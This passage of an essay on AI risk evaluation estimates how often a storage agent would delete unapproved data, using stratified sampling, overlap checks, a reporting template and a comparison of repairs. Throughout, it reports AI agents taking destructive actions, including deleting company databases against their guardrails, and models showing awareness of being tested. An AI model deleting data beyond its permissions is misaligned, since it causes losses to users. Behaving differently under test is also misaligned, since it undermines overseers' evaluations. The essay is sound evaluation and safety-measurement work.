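If the aim is to estimate the total number of deletions, though, most of the runs should go to ordinary tasks. Even 300 clean runs of the C-only class couldn't rule out a failure rate just under 1 percent. This class is so common that a rate of 1 percent would mean 44 deletions per 100,000 tasks, more than four times the estimated total. A standard rule from survey sampling gives the most efficient split:

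runs in a class ∝ P(class) × √[failure rate × (1 − failure rate)]

With the independent probabilities, 44 percent of the runs go to C only, 34 percent to A and C, 17 percent to B and C, and 5 percent to A, B and C. About 11,300 runs would give a standard error of 10 percent of the total. Drawing tasks at random would take about a million runs to reach the same precision. To get this reduction, the team needs to know the class probabilities and run a small pilot to get rough failure rates for the formula.

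The list of conditions may also be incomplete. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits while working. The storage team hasn't included that condition, but it could add a simulated colleague who edits the same files in some runs and see whether the failure rate changes.

### Which probability to measure next

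If the three conditions are independent, doubling the estimated frequency of just one would raise the total from 9.5 per 100,000 to 14.5 for A, 16.0 for B or 19.0 for C. The overlap between A and B matters more, because it could be anything from zero to 2 percent of tasks without changing the frequency of either, and the total would range from 6.9 to 32.5 per 100,000 depending on the overlap.

The team can also measure the overlap quickly by pulling out 50 logged tasks in which the backup tool failed and reading the instructions. About 5 should be unclear if the conditions are independent, and about 27 if A and B coincide as above, so an afternoon's reading could settle the question. Counting tasks that meet all three conditions would be slower, because the team would expect to find only one in 10,000 logged tasks under independence and five or six in the other case.

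The team should then check how often the agent has write access when A and B coincide. If staff grant extra permissions during emergencies, the agent could have write access in 10 percent of those cases instead of 5 percent. The worst class alone would then cause 33 deletions per 100,000 tasks instead of 16.5.

### What the decision-maker needs to see

A manager who reads only "the agent deleted data in 30 percent of runs" might cancel a useful product, while one who reads only "9.5 per 100,000" might approve a dangerous one. A report on the choice of scenarios should let the manager trace both figures to their assumptions:

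| Item | Entry for the storage agent |
|---|---|
| Breach | Deletion of unapproved data in at least 1% of runs, with the grader and its error rates |
| System tested | Model version, standing instructions, tools and permissions |
| Reference distribution | Source and dates of the frequencies; any users left out; whether anyone has measured the overlap of A and B |
| Plausibility floor | 1 in 100,000, from ten tolerated deletions in a million tasks |
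| Scenarios found | Probability, failure rate and number of fresh runs for each |
| Expected deletions | 95 a year if A and B are independent; about 70 to 325 across all possible overlaps |
| Findings below the floor | The role-play, and the total probability of everything the floor excluded |
| Realism | How often a judge mistakes test runs for real ones, and how often the agent mentions a test |
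| Judgements | The name of whoever chose each number that nobody measured |

Parts of such a report already exist. When OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on simulated internal tasks, it also reported that the models' reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of Astra's runs and 2.8 percent of Sol's. It then removed the tasks on which either model showed this awareness and found that Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This check helps, but it can't catch awareness that doesn't appear in a model's reasoning.

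If testing finds no failures, a report on the storage agent should also give the number of runs and the resulting upper bound on the failure rate. In OpenAI's workplace tests, which included ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources, Sol took destructive actions in 2.9 percent of cases and Astra in 0.0 percent. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

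The manager also needs to know how serious a deletion is. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied reports of file damage by agents and found that 40 percent of the cases with a known outcome were at least partly unrecoverable. At that rate, 38 of the 95 yearly deletions would cause permanent losses. The true share is probably lower, since few people report a file they quickly restored. In the PocketOS case, the hosting company later recovered the data, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

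Finally, the report should estimate what each repair would achieve:

| Repair | Deletions a year, A and B independent | Deletions a year, A and B coinciding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 210 |
| Unclear instructions no longer raise the failure rate | 45 | 45 |
| Backup errors no longer raise the failure rate | 30 | 30 |
| Write access in 1% of tasks instead of 5% | 19 | 42 |
| Both of the last two repairs | 6 | 6 |

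The figure of 45 for unclear instructions is optimistic because it assumes that the agent always asks when it should. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, agents asked the user a question in 1.7 to 44.5 percent of runs, depending on the model and the software around it. Limits on access don't rely on the agent's judgement. After an agent deleted the database of the course provider DataTalks.Club, the provider's owner added backups, daily restore tests and deletion protection but left the agent as it was, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*.

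With a tolerance of ten deletions a year, the company shouldn't launch the agent unrepaired, whatever the overlap. If it can make only one repair, the better choice depends on the overlap. Restricting write access works better if A and B are independent, and dealing with backup errors works better if A and B often coincide. Only both repairs together bring the number of deletions below ten a year.
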